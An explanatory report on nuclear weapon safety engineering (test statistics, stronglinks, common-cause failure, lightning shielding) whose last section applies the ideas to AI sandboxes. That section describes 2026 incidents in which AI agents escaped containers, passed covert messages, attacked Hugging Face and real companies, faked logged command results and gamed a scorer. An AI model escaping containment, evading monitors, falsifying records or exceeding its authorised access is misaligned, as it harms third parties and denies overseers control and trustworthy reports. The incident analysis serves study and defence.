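| Claimed probability of failure | Failure-free tests for 50% confidence | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 693 | 2,995 |
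| One in a million | 693,147 | about 3 million |
| One in a billion | about 693 million | about 3 billion |

If one test in the one-in-a-thousand series failed, 50% confidence would require nearly 1,700 tests instead of 693. Brewer adds that 700 tests cover only "one particular subset of conditions", so a hotter fire or a different kind of impact would need its own series. These tests often destroy the hardware. Darby's calculations use populations of 100 to 5,000 items, and 5,000 could represent the whole stockpile. Testing for one in a million would use up more than 130 times that many. Wolfgang estimates that such testing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the factories would ever make for the weapons.

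Accident records are even weaker evidence. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which produced a nuclear detonation. If each counts as a passed test, they support 50% confidence that the risk of a nuclear detonation is below about one in fifty per accident. Even that is generous, because the accidents involved many different designs and some weapons contained no fissile material. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort about the next.

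A single device that has to meet one in a million alone needs 693,147 tests. Splitting the task between two stronglinks reduces the total to 1,386, or 693 for each. But this reduction depends entirely on the assumption that they fail independently, and testing them separately cannot show whether one event would defeat both.

Brewer acknowledges in his slides that Sandia *asserts* that its designs meet the numerical requirements, and that a standard test programme cannot prove that they do.

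### What the claim rests on

Brewer bases the assertion on design from first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. First principles here are inherent characteristics of materials, for which Donnell's examples are melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength. A material's melting point does not depend on how the accident began, and engineers can measure it on small samples without burning a warhead.

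How soon a capacitor inside a warhead fails in a fire depends on both its melting point and how quickly heat reaches it through the surrounding structure. The laboratories predict this using computer models of heat, impact and electrical behaviour. According to Weaver, they use physical tests to calibrate the models and to cover some complex conditions that the models cannot represent accurately. A few tests can then support predictions about many fires, provided that the models are accurate for fires nobody has tested.

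Brewer lists five attributes that a safety feature needs before anyone can call its response predictable. A thermal weaklink shows what each one requires:

- **Identifiable:** engineers can point to the critical parameter, such as the temperature at which a particular material melts.
- **Analyzable:** available methods can handle it, for example by calculating how quickly heat reaches the material.
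- **Testable:** a physical test can demonstrate it, such as heating sample capacitors until they fail.
- **Controllable:** the factory can produce the same property repeatedly, so that the thousandth capacitor melts like the first.
- **Verifiable:** engineers can show that the critical parameters met their requirements.

The last is difficult because, as Donnell points out, testing finished hardware against accident conditions often destroys it, so the parts that go into weapons often can't be tested this way themselves. Manufacturers therefore closely control the materials, the process and any design changes, and the laboratories keep testing samples throughout a weapon's life.

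Designers also prefer passive features. Brewer defines an active feature as one that must change state or act to make the system safe, such as a car's air bag. A passive feature, such as a physical barrier, is already in its safe state. A shut stronglink is passive because it protects the weapon by staying shut. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's handbook, weapons must meet their safety requirements in an accident with or without human intervention, so designers can't rely on a crew to act.

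The weaklink doesn't fit this definition neatly. Brewer describes it as working passively, yet it has to break before it protects anything. Like a barrier, it needs no sensor, power supply or command, because the heat that threatens the stronglink also destroys the weaklink. Unlike a wall, it depends on an event happening in time. Brewer accepts even active features if the physics behind them is solid for the relevant conditions.

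The remaining support is independent assessment. In Donnell's account, the designers alone must show that a design is safe, and everyone else's job is to challenge them. The safety department that Sandia set up in 1968 still does this work. Brewer reports that it has separate funding and management, answers directly to the laboratory's executives and can question any aspect of safety from design to dismantlement. These arrangements protect assessors from pressure by a weapon's design team, but they are less effective against a mistaken belief held across the laboratory, such as the one Sandia's engineers once held that fire would safely break circuits.

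### Working from the inside out

Assessors also need a way to find hazards without starting from a list of accidents. Brewer's "inside out" analysis starts with the simplest arrangement of parts that could cause harm, which in a warhead is the high explosive around the fissile material. Engineers work out which kinds, sources and paths of energy could make that arrangement dangerous, and whether any information could contribute. They then add the next part of the design and ask the same questions, repeating this until they have analysed the complete weapon.

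Brewer sorts the energy routes into three classes. In a back door scenario, energy sets off the high explosive directly, with little or no involvement from the detonation system. In a side door scenario, energy operates the detonation system but doesn't come from the weapon's intended energy source or any other suitable source inside it. In a front door scenario, the energy comes from one of those internal sources. When only the explosive and fissile material are present, the back door is the only route to consider. Adding the detonation system introduces the side door, and adding its energy source introduces the front door.

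The analysis covers every stage of assembly, so it includes incomplete weapons, such as a warhead on a production line, one being dismantled, or one that has lost parts in a crash. A safety case written only for the finished weapon could miss a hazard that exists when some of the protective parts are absent. Brewer claims that repeating the analysis during design yields an "arguably complete" set of safety features. The word "arguably" is fair, because engineers who overlook a kind of energy at the first step may overlook it at every later one.

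In Brewer's account, designers also work step by step, starting with incompatibility and then adding isolation, stronglinks and weaklinks in that order. Each addition deals with a problem that the earlier steps leave unsolved.

### Causes that two layers share

The most serious objection to the arithmetic, which Sandia's own staff raise, is that multiplying asserted probabilities can hide a single cause that would make both layers fail. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, calls the multiplication "mathematically expedient" but warns that it requires "great confidence" in the independence of the subsystems. Weaver adds that true independence gets harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex.

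Darby shows how much a shared cause matters. Let C be an event that defeats both of two items, and let A and B be their separate failures. If C, A and B are independent of one another, the probability that both items fail is:

P(C) + P(A)P(B) − P(C)P(A)P(B)

Darby's example is a nuclear power plant with two safety pumps, at least one of which must run. A shared cause that makes both pumps fail has a probability of 0.02, and each pump has a 0.03 probability of failing separately. The probability that both fail is therefore about 0.021, almost all of it from the shared cause. An analyst who gave each pump a failure probability of 0.05 and assumed independence would get 0.0025, which is about eight times too low.

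The effect is larger with the notional warhead's smaller probabilities. Suppose each stronglink fails once in a thousand accidents, and one in a hundred of those failures (an invented share) has a cause that defeats both. The shared cause would then defeat both stronglinks in one accident in 100,000. Adding independent failures brings the total to about eleven in a million, eleven times the Walske limit. Both stronglinks would still meet their individual targets, and tests on either one would reveal nothing wrong.

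Two layers meet the limit only if the probability of a shared cause of failure is below one in a million. Tests cannot establish that directly, for the same reason they cannot for a single device. Engineers must still defend a one-in-a-million claim, but the claim is now about what the layers have in common.

Shared causes can also affect many weapons at once, for example when a material ages badly in every weapon that contains it. Darby considers 500 components, each allowed a failure probability of 10 in 100,000. Eighty of them share a defect that has a 3 in 100,000 chance of making them all fail together. The average for all 500 is 8.5 in 100,000, which is within the limit but doesn't reflect the chance that eighty fail at once. Darby therefore recommends a detailed evaluation whenever two or more components in the stockpile might share a safety defect.

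People tend to overestimate independence, and Brewer's 2009 slides give several reasons. Two inspectors with the same faulty training may miss the same defect. Someone who checks a colleague's work expects few errors and so misses more of them. Extra safeguards can encourage people to take more risks, as when a factory speeds up production after adding inspectors. Expecting few errors could be a problem for independent assessors too, because they also check work that somebody else believes to be sound.

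Brewer's remedy is to build in differences that engineers can identify and justify, which the 2014 slides group under function, time and physical separation. Two stronglinks might use different materials, mechanisms or forms of energy. One might respond only to slow operation and the other only to quick operation, so a single jolt is unlikely to move both. Barriers or intervening structures can separate the two stronglinks. The 2018 slides add different design teams, along with reviewers who search for dependencies.

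Brewer also suggests that engineers ask what they would have to redesign if they changed the signal that opens one safety feature. If they would have to alter both features, the two may not be independent. He wants each claim of independence written out, naming the threat and the differences that protect against it, so that reviewers have something specific to challenge.

These remedies make a shared cause less likely, but they do not supply a value for P(C). Brewer acknowledges that checking whether events meet the formal definition of independence requires enough data, and quotes a statistics textbook that calls any other basis for declaring events independent "necessarily subjective". Darby also cautions that different components can still share a cause of failure. Replacing one of two electric pumps with a steam-driven pump may help, but the same crew may maintain both pumps, and both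 may stand in the same hot room.

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), Leveson, who teaches engineering at MIT, makes the broader objection that combining the reliabilities of separate parts misses accidents in which no part fails. The Mars Polar Lander crashed after its software treated a normal signal from the unfolding legs as a sign of landing and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications. At Goldsboro, similarly, several of the bomb's devices operated as designed because the bomb really was falling.

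Yet Leveson calls the three-principle approach to preventing accidental detonation "brilliant". She credits its success to simple mechanical devices and to designers who avoided software and complex designs. On this view, the notional warhead is convincing mainly because it has so few parts that engineers can work out how each might affect the others. More layers would improve the product on paper, but each would add interactions to examine.

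## Lightning on a metal enclosure, and the openings in the wall

In the notional warhead, a metal shell kept out the current from a fallen power line. Lightning is a harder test because it delivers far more current and can melt a hole in the metal. Sandia has struck metal samples with artificial lightning and measured the voltages behind them. A solid metal wall protects extremely well against lightning, and most of the difficulty comes from holes, seams and cables.

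### Why current stays on the outside

A Faraday cage is a closed conducting shell that shields its contents from outside electricity. An outside electric field moves the free electrons in the metal until their own field cancels it within the shell, so a stationary charge outside produces no electric field inside. Current that enters the shell at one point and leaves at another flows through the metal, which is a much easier path than the insulated parts inside. The whole shell stays at nearly the same voltage. Current flows through a part only if there is a voltage difference across it, so the contents can be safe even when the shell is at a high voltage relative to the ground.

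Rapidly changing currents also stay near the outer surface, which physicists call the skin effect. A changing current creates a changing magnetic field, and this induces further currents that cancel the flow deeper in the metal. What remains weakens exponentially with depth. The skin depth, δ, is the depth at which the current has fallen to about 37% (1/e) of its value at the surface:

δ = 1/√(πfμσ)

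Here f is the frequency, μ is the metal's magnetic permeability and σ is its electrical conductivity. For aluminium, μ is about 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre and σ about 3.5 × 10⁷ siemens per metre. At 60 Hz, the frequency of American mains power, the formula gives 0.011 metres, or 11 mm. Because frequency is under the square root, a hundredfold increase in frequency makes the skin depth ten times smaller. For a generic aluminium sheet 3 mm thick, the results are:

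| Frequency | Skin depth | Thickness of the sheet in skin depths | Share remaining at the far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | 11 mm | 0.27 | 76% |
| 10 kHz | 0.85 mm | 3.5 | 3% |
| 1 MHz | 0.085 mm | 35 | about 5 parts in 10¹⁶ |

The values in the last column are based on simple exponential decay and leave out the enclosure's shape and reflection at its surfaces, so they show the trend but not the exact shielding.

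Most of the energy in lightning lies between about 10 kHz and 1 MHz, according to a U.S. Department of Energy report (1999). The sheet stops most of the field at the bottom of that range and practically all of it at the top. At 60 Hz, the current from a fallen power line spreads almost evenly through the metal, so the skin effect hardly helps. The shell still protects the contents because it carries the current around them and keeps its own voltage nearly uniform. But slowly changing magnetic fields pass through thin aluminium fairly easily and can induce small voltages in loops of wire inside.

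A rough calculation shows how little voltage lightning produces inside a solid metal enclosure. A hypothetical aluminium cylinder, 30 cm across with a 3 mm wall, has a resistance of about ten millionths of an ohm per metre of length. If a severe lightning current of 200,000 amperes flowed evenly through the full thickness of the wall, the voltage along the inner surface would be only about 2 volts per metre. The skin effect would reduce it further for a short pulse. Breaks in the wall produce much larger voltages.

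### A slow current opens the wall

A lightning flash can carry two very different kinds of current, and the Department of Energy's 1999 report gives typical values for both. A return stroke, the bright surge that people see, reaches about 30,000 amperes in three millionths of a second and falls to half that within another 50 millionths. A flash typically has four strokes. In a quarter to a half of flashes that hit the ground, a much weaker continuing current also flows, typically 150 amperes for 0.15 seconds.

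The continuing current is weaker than the return stroke, but it melts the metal, while the return stroke barely marks it. This is because the heat where the arc touches the metal depends mainly on the charge moved. The continuing current moves about 22 coulombs (150 amperes × 0.15 seconds), compared with about 2 for a typical return stroke.

*Protection Characteristics of a Faraday Cage Compromised by Lightning Burnthrough* (Warne, Jorgenson and colleagues, 2012) describes the dangerous sequence. The undamaged wall keeps out the first return stroke. If the wall is thin enough, the continuing current then melts a hole one or two centimetres wide, and the next return stroke can send energy through the hole to a nearby cable. The energy may arrive as an electric field, a magnetic field, current through the hot ionised gas in the hole, or a spark jumping through the hole to the cable. This sequence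 fits Donnell's advice to assume that the hazards in an accident arrive in the worst possible order.

Sandia first measured these effects in the early 1990s. Schnetzer, Fisher and Dinallo (1994), in *Measured Responses of Internal Enclosures and Cables Due to Burnthrough Penetration*, simulated lightning burning through the outer case of a weapon. They placed metal structures and samples of detonator cable directly behind the point of penetration. The highest voltages they reported were 126 volts on a structure and 46 volts on a cable, which they judged well below any level that could threaten nuclear safety.

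Warne and colleagues repeated and extended the tests and found voltages of several hundred volts. Their table of the 1994 results, which also draws on laboratory notes, includes one reading of 176 volts. The highest voltage in a test series is therefore a poor guide to the highest voltage possible, even when the same laboratory uses the same simulator.

A melted hole is also much harder to predict than a solid wall. In some of the 1994 tests, the engineers drilled a hole about 3 mm wide in an aluminium sheet and struck the sheet with a single return stroke of about 50,000 amperes. An object 10 mm behind the sheet reached 94 volts, but one 20 mm behind it reached only 4 volts. When the lightning melted its own hole and a second stroke followed, objects 30 mm behind the sheet reached 16 volts in one test and 64 volts in another. The test that produced 16 volts left two holes instead of one.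 Warne and colleagues suggest that the second stroke may have pushed the arc to a new spot, where the continuing current burned through again.

The claim that an intact metal wall protects against lightning rests on the wall's conductivity and thickness, which engineers can measure in advance. Those properties give less support to the claim about a damaged wall, because a jagged hole full of hot gas is harder to describe. A researcher at the lightning simulator told Sandia Lab News, the laboratory's newspaper, that because the physics is so complex, confidence ultimately comes from testing.

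### How much leakage the detonators can tolerate

Whether several hundred volts matters depends on the voltage the parts inside need to operate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a barrier lets in at most 10 volts. It has a hundredfold margin if the parts need at least 1,000 volts, but it is unsafe if they respond to 5.

Detonators differ greatly in the current needed to fire them. An ordinary electric blasting cap fires when a modest current heats a wire inside it. Other types need a very large current that rises very quickly, which few accidental sources can provide. A barrier can protect a high-threshold detonator more easily, because it needs to block only energy that could reach the threshold.

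The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report *Indirect Lightning Safety Assessment Methodology* (Ong, Perkins and colleagues, 2009) compares what lightning does to a detonator with what the detonator can withstand. It starts with voltage, because that is the easiest to calculate, then moves to current and finally energy. A detonator needs enough of all three to fire, so analysts can dismiss the hazard as soon as one is far too low.

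Their hypothetical example shows how a large voltage can appear inside a conducting building. A conductor's inductance is the voltage that appears across it for a given rate of change in current. The imaginary building has an inductance of 0.25 microhenries, and the lightning current rises by 400,000 amperes per microsecond:

V = inductance × rate of change of current = 0.25 × 400,000 = 100,000 volts

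If the building is 10 metres tall, the field inside is about 10,000 volts per metre. A detonator cable and a metal object with a combined length of two metres would act as an antenna and could put about 10,000 volts on the detonator. In this example, that voltage is too high to dismiss, so the analysts next estimate how likely it is to occur and how likely the detonator is to break down under it.

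Laboratories usually estimate the threshold by testing a modest number of detonators and extrapolating from the results. The estimate consists of a voltage and a small remaining probability of detonation below it, such as one in a thousand. Ong and colleagues suggest multiplying that probability by the chance that lightning produces a higher voltage, but they warn that the product is optimistic. One reason is that it omits cases in which lightning produces a lower voltage and an unusually sensitive detonator fires.

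The Department of Energy's 1999 report was stricter. It assumed that weapon components, particularly detonators, had no inherent protection against lightning, because adequate data on the many types involved were not readily available. This cautious assumption leaves engineers without a known threshold below which leakage is harmless, so they have to keep lightning current off the weapon altogether.

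### Buildings as Faraday cages

The 1999 report concerns the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle American nuclear weapons. A partly dismantled weapon may lack some of the protection of a complete one, so the building has to provide it. The report estimated that lightning would strike the area containing the assembly buildings about 2.2 times a year, and a given work area about once in 70 years.

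Pantex had lightning rods on some buildings and overhead wires above others. Sandia tested rods by triggering lightning with rockets. Even when lightning struck a rod directly, almost all of the current flowed through the steel reinforcing bars in the concrete, because the bars have much lower impedance, meaning they oppose the changing current less. A strike to an overhead wire could also induce currents in the steel and produce voltages indoors as high as those from a direct hit.

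The engineers therefore treated the steel as the main protection. Its bars in the walls, roof and floor form what the Department of Energy calls a "basic, but imperfect Faraday cage". Workers improve it by bonding, or electrically connecting, every metal pipe and cable conduit to the steel close to where it enters. Devices on the power circuits limit surges. The remaining protection is distance or insulation between the weapon and anything that might carry current.

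Even with everything bonded, the calculated worst-case voltages inside ranged from about 4,000 volts in most of one steel-arched bay to about 141,000 volts in some older rooms. The high voltages came mainly from poor connections between sections of steel. In the older rooms, the steel in the floor was not joined to the steel in the walls. In many others, the builders had deliberately left long gaps in the steel so that the roof would give way and release the pressure of an accidental explosion, but these gaps also raised the voltage that lightning could produce inside. The worst case was 33,000 volts in a design with gaps no longer than five feet (1.5 metres), and 115,000 volts in one with an 86-foot (26-metre) gap.

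According to the report, an unbonded pipe could carry millions of volts directly into the room, so a single missing connection could be worse than all the gaps in the steel.

Engineers can test this kind of barrier without destroying it. Sandia's staff fed a weak signal of 10 or 15 volts into a building's lightning protection system and measured the electric field inside. In simple cases they could scale the result up to a lightning current, because the voltage inside rises in proportion to the current outside as long as nothing sparks or melts. Tests with rocket-triggered lightning gave consistent results. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), an independent federal body that oversees safety at such sites, reported that Sandia had finished this testing at all the selected Pantex buildings by August 2002.

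A test shows a building's condition only on the day of the test. In 2021 a subcontractor replaced the fire sprinklers in one of the work areas at Pantex and removed the clamp that bonded the sprinkler pipe to the building, according to *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 4, 2022* (Gurevitch and Bradisse, 2022). The clamp was not on the drawings, and the subcontractor had no authorisation to remove it. The subcontractor did not reattach it and left part of it balanced above a door. Several teams inspected the work and approved the area for use, and it operated for six months before a member of the safety board's staff noticed the loose clamp. The plant then checked every other nuclear explosive building where similar work had taken place in the previous four years and found no more cases.

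The 1999 team had acknowledged in its report that its approach "ultimately relies on facility personnel" to keep weapons far enough from the walls or properly insulated. The plant also stopped some operations during lightning warnings. The team would not count on a chance spark to divert current away from a weapon, whereas Sandia's early designers had counted on a fire to melt solder in a helpful way.

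### Metal that conducts well and metal that survives

A warhead's barrier has to withstand a crash as well as electric current. Sandia National Laboratories' *Student Research Projects* (2018) presents simulations of a generic Faraday cage hitting the ground at the angle most likely to break it. An aluminium cage failed at about 3 metres per second and a titanium one at about 4, while a stainless steel one survived up to about 59. The slides recommend ductile metals, which stretch and bend before they tear.

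The stainless steel in the comparison is the toughest of the metals, but it conducts electricity only about one twenty-fifth as well as aluminium, so its skin depth is about five times greater. At 10 kHz, that is more than 4 mm, so a 3 mm steel sheet would be thinner than one skin depth. Designers have to choose a metal and a thickness that provide both enough toughness and enough shielding.

Joints are another weakness. In the same slides, simple bolted joints failed at 12 metres per second and clamped joints at 14, while two other designs did not fail until 72. The results come from simplified student models and do not describe any weapon. They suggest that, as at Pantex, a barrier is likely to fail first where its sections meet.

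### Stronglinks and cables

A warhead's barrier needs some openings, and each must let the intended energy through and block the rest. An opening for ordinary signals can do this based on voltage. *Varistor-initiated arcs in lightning arrestor connectors* describes a plug that normally carries signals but diverts current to its metal shell if the voltage rises too high. Many such connectors rely on a spark across a gas-filled gap. The voltage at which the spark starts is hard to control, because it depends on the spacing and surface of the electrodes and on the gas between them. Solid-state components respond more precisely but cannot carry as much current, so the developers combined them with a spark gap.

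Designers are still adding this kind of protection to old weapons. In *Updated weapons head to sea*, Spivey (2026) reports the completion of an update to the W88, a submarine-launched warhead that entered service in 1988. The update's safety improvements included a lightning-arrestor connector.

A stronglink has a harder job, because it has to pass the energy that can fire the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood describe how designers changed the way stronglinks block that energy. The first generation, from the early 1970s, used metal contacts. When the contacts were apart, the gap between them formed part of the barrier. But a spark can cross a gap if the voltage is high enough. A fast lightning current can produce high voltages across breaks in a conductor, so the contacts were potentially weak against one of the threats the barrier was meant to stop.

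The second generation, from the early 1980s, included stronglinks that pass energy magnetically. They work like a transformer, in which a changing current in one coil produces a current in another without electrical contact. A steady current cannot cross a transformer. In these stronglinks, little energy can cross between the coils until movable magnetic pieces are in the right position. According to Plummer and Greenwood, designers developed these stronglinks to stop any substantial energy from crossing even in extreme conditions.

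In some designs, the cables to the detonators left the firing system's housing and passed through the barrier around the explosives. Analysts identified several possible accidents that would expose those cables, and energy reaching an exposed cable could bypass the firing system's stronglinks, however well they worked. Lawrence Livermore responded with a stronglink at the detonator, which mechanically interrupts the path from the detonator to the main explosive. It keeps the detonator safe even if an accident tears the firing system away from the explosives.

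The magnetic switch improved the intended opening, and the detonator stronglink dealt with a route around it. Plummer and Greenwood describe similar aims for the continuing work, which were to make the energy needed for detonation more specialised and the safety device harder to bypass. One approach under development in 1998 was to start detonation with light, because an accident is much less likely to produce the right light than an electric current.

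Not every weapon in the stockpile received the improvements. In 1998, the oldest American weapons still had no stronglinks that responded to a special pattern, and their firing systems had no room for them. Space also limited newer designs. Plummer and Greenwood would prefer that the two stronglinks in a weapon transfer energy in different ways and be paired with different weaklinks, but they acknowledge that designers did not always achieve this.

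### Five conditions for a strong claim

The strong safety claim for an exclusion region depends on five conditions:

1. Harm requires a measurable quantity to exceed a known threshold.
2. Fixed material properties limit how much of that quantity gets through the barrier.
3. The openings are few, and engineers know all of them.
4. The accident does not search for openings.
5. The weapon becomes permanently inoperable before the wall fails.

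When a detonator's threshold is known, engineers can compare it with the energy that could reach the detonator, which is more precise than a general requirement to keep energy out. The voltage, current and energy a detonator needs can all be measured, though the tests leave some uncertainty about each. The 1999 Pantex team had no usable thresholds, so it had to treat every current on a weapon as dangerous.

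Material properties limit the share of the energy that gets through the wall, but not how much arrives. Engineers use 200,000 amperes as a severe lightning current because only about 1% of return strokes are stronger, though some flashes exceed 300,000. A stronger current matters little while the wall is intact. In the aluminium cylinder described earlier, a current of 400,000 amperes would raise the voltage along the inner surface from 2 volts per metre to 4. The current matters more once there is a hole, because small differences in the hole's shape or the arc's position can then change the result considerably.

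Having few openings makes it practical to examine each one. Donnell therefore asks designers to minimise the number of safety-critical parts while making sure that the set is complete. Designers must keep checking for new openings, as the missing clamp at Pantex shows, and an accident can itself make an opening in a thin wall. This is easier to manage in a sealed warhead than in a building, where contractors routinely run new pipes through the walls.

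Lightning does not search for openings, which is easy to overlook because no accident does. Electric current divides among all available paths, so some will flow through an opening near the strike. But lightning cannot change its approach after a failure or wait until somebody removes a clamp. At one strike in 70 years, the chance that lightning would hit the Pantex work area during the six months without the clamp was about 0.7%. Someone looking for a way in could have gone straight to the unbonded pipe. Likewise, the odds against an accident producing a stronglink's pattern do not apply to a person who has learned it.

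The last condition covers accidents too severe for the wall, and it depends on the weaklink failing first. A fuel fire heats both the weaklink and the barrier, so the weaklink has time to fail. Lightning can melt a small hole in thin metal in less than a second, while nearby parts may still be cool and working. A weaklink designed for fire may therefore give no protection against burn-through. The safety claim then depends on making the wall thick enough to prevent a hole, or on showing that whatever comes through the hole stays below the detonators' threshold.

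## AI sandboxes and the breakouts of 2026

Developers usually contain an AI system with a sandbox, a software environment meant to limit what a program can read, change or contact. They need one because many models now work as agents. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

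### Permissions, containers, virtual machines and network rules

A running program normally can't access the disk or the network directly. It sends a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which checks the program's permissions and carries out or refuses the request. The simplest sandbox runs a program under an account with few permissions. This sandbox fails if somebody grants one permission too many, or if a flaw in the kernel lets the program act as an administrator.

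The kernel gives the processes in a container their own view of the machine's files, running programs and network settings, so the container looks like a whole computer to a program inside it. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a single flaw in it can expose every container and the machine itself.

A virtual machine has its own kernel running on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among the virtual machines and keeps them apart. Code that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine must still exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated devices to get out. Engineers generally consider a virtual machine harder to escape than a container because it exposes less code to attack.

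Network rules control which addresses a sandbox may contact. If the rules sit on the same machine as the sandbox, a program that takes over the machine can change them. The rules also control only the first step of a connection. If they let a sandbox reach an internal service that has internet access, a program in the sandbox that can make the service forward its requests can reach the internet too.

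Somebody has to switch on each of these walls, configure it correctly and update it when researchers find flaws. A metal shell can corrode or separate at a joint, but nobody can turn off its conductivity by editing a file.

### From Lampson to the 2017 guidelines

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty in 1973, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considered a customer running a program on private data, which the program may secretly pass to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because one program can signal to another through anything the first can change and the second can observe. For example, if only one program at a time may open a certain file, the first can open and close it in a pattern, which the second can read by checking whether the file is busy. The load on the machine can also carry a message. Lampson added that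 if a confined program can call another program, that program must be either trusted or confined as well.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, applied the problem to AI. They looked up the common virtualisation and sandboxing products in a public database of security flaws. Every major product they checked had critical flaws reported in the previous two years, and the rate of new reports suggested that many more remained. They therefore proposed combining several dissimilar mechanisms, so that one flaw would not open the whole container, and adding tripwires to detect dangerous behaviour. Sandia's designers gave a weapon's two stronglinks different mechanisms for similar reasons.

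Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a way to test AI systems while developers worked on making them safe in other respects, not as a long-term solution. They warned that disconnecting a system from the internet does not protect the tests or the monitoring software.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each run had its own container without direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so their containers could reach an internal package store called Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet for them. The store was the deliberate opening in the containers' isolation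 and, like a stronglink, had to pass the intended traffic and block everything else.

It had already failed at this several times. During training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the store, and on 26 May they used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several such signs.

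On 8 July agents found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through the rebuilt store. Two researchers from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research investigated what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. By 13 July, according to OpenAI's report, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

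In one episode on 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that held its container and then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that attempt, so the agent went around them through the package store.

From 13 to 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure. They escaped from a container through a recent, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, a risk for containers because they share the host's kernel. They eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI discovered the intrusion through an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a breach.

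Impossible tasks drove much of this behaviour. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and they soon worked out how to generate the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on attempts to steal solutions. METR's explanation fits better because the agents could already generate the answers. The scorer did not actually check how they had obtained them, so according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained nothing in their scores.

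METR's investigators had the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, so the account of the agents' behaviour has independent support. There is less independent support for the account of the security failures. OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, and the two organisations agreed on its questions. Those questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. To validate its key findings, OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others.

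The two reports also seem to disagree about whether agents tampered with records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had faked the recorded result of a command. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if OpenAI means that no agent rewrote a log afterwards. METR also found that no agent had managed to do that by 13 July. But a log that accurately records a faked result can still mislead whoever reads it. Babcock and colleagues had said that disconnection would not remove this threat to tests and monitoring.

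OpenAI has since removed the package store from this research environment and now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and in the wider cluster. Automated monitors read the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and evaluation that involves tools. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this type of behaviour.

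### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. The review missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which found no other cases as severe.

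All four cases happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | Runs | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
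| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that it was real |

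In July Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend), because the models had received false information about their surroundings. It revised that view in September and now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and pursued their task recklessly.

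Some of the evidence comes from replaying the incidents. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript after editing the text to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but acted much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most replays. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

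Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Partners must also check that each task has a solution, and write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions that may be false. In Anthropic's own evaluations, a classifier looks for escape attempts, blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

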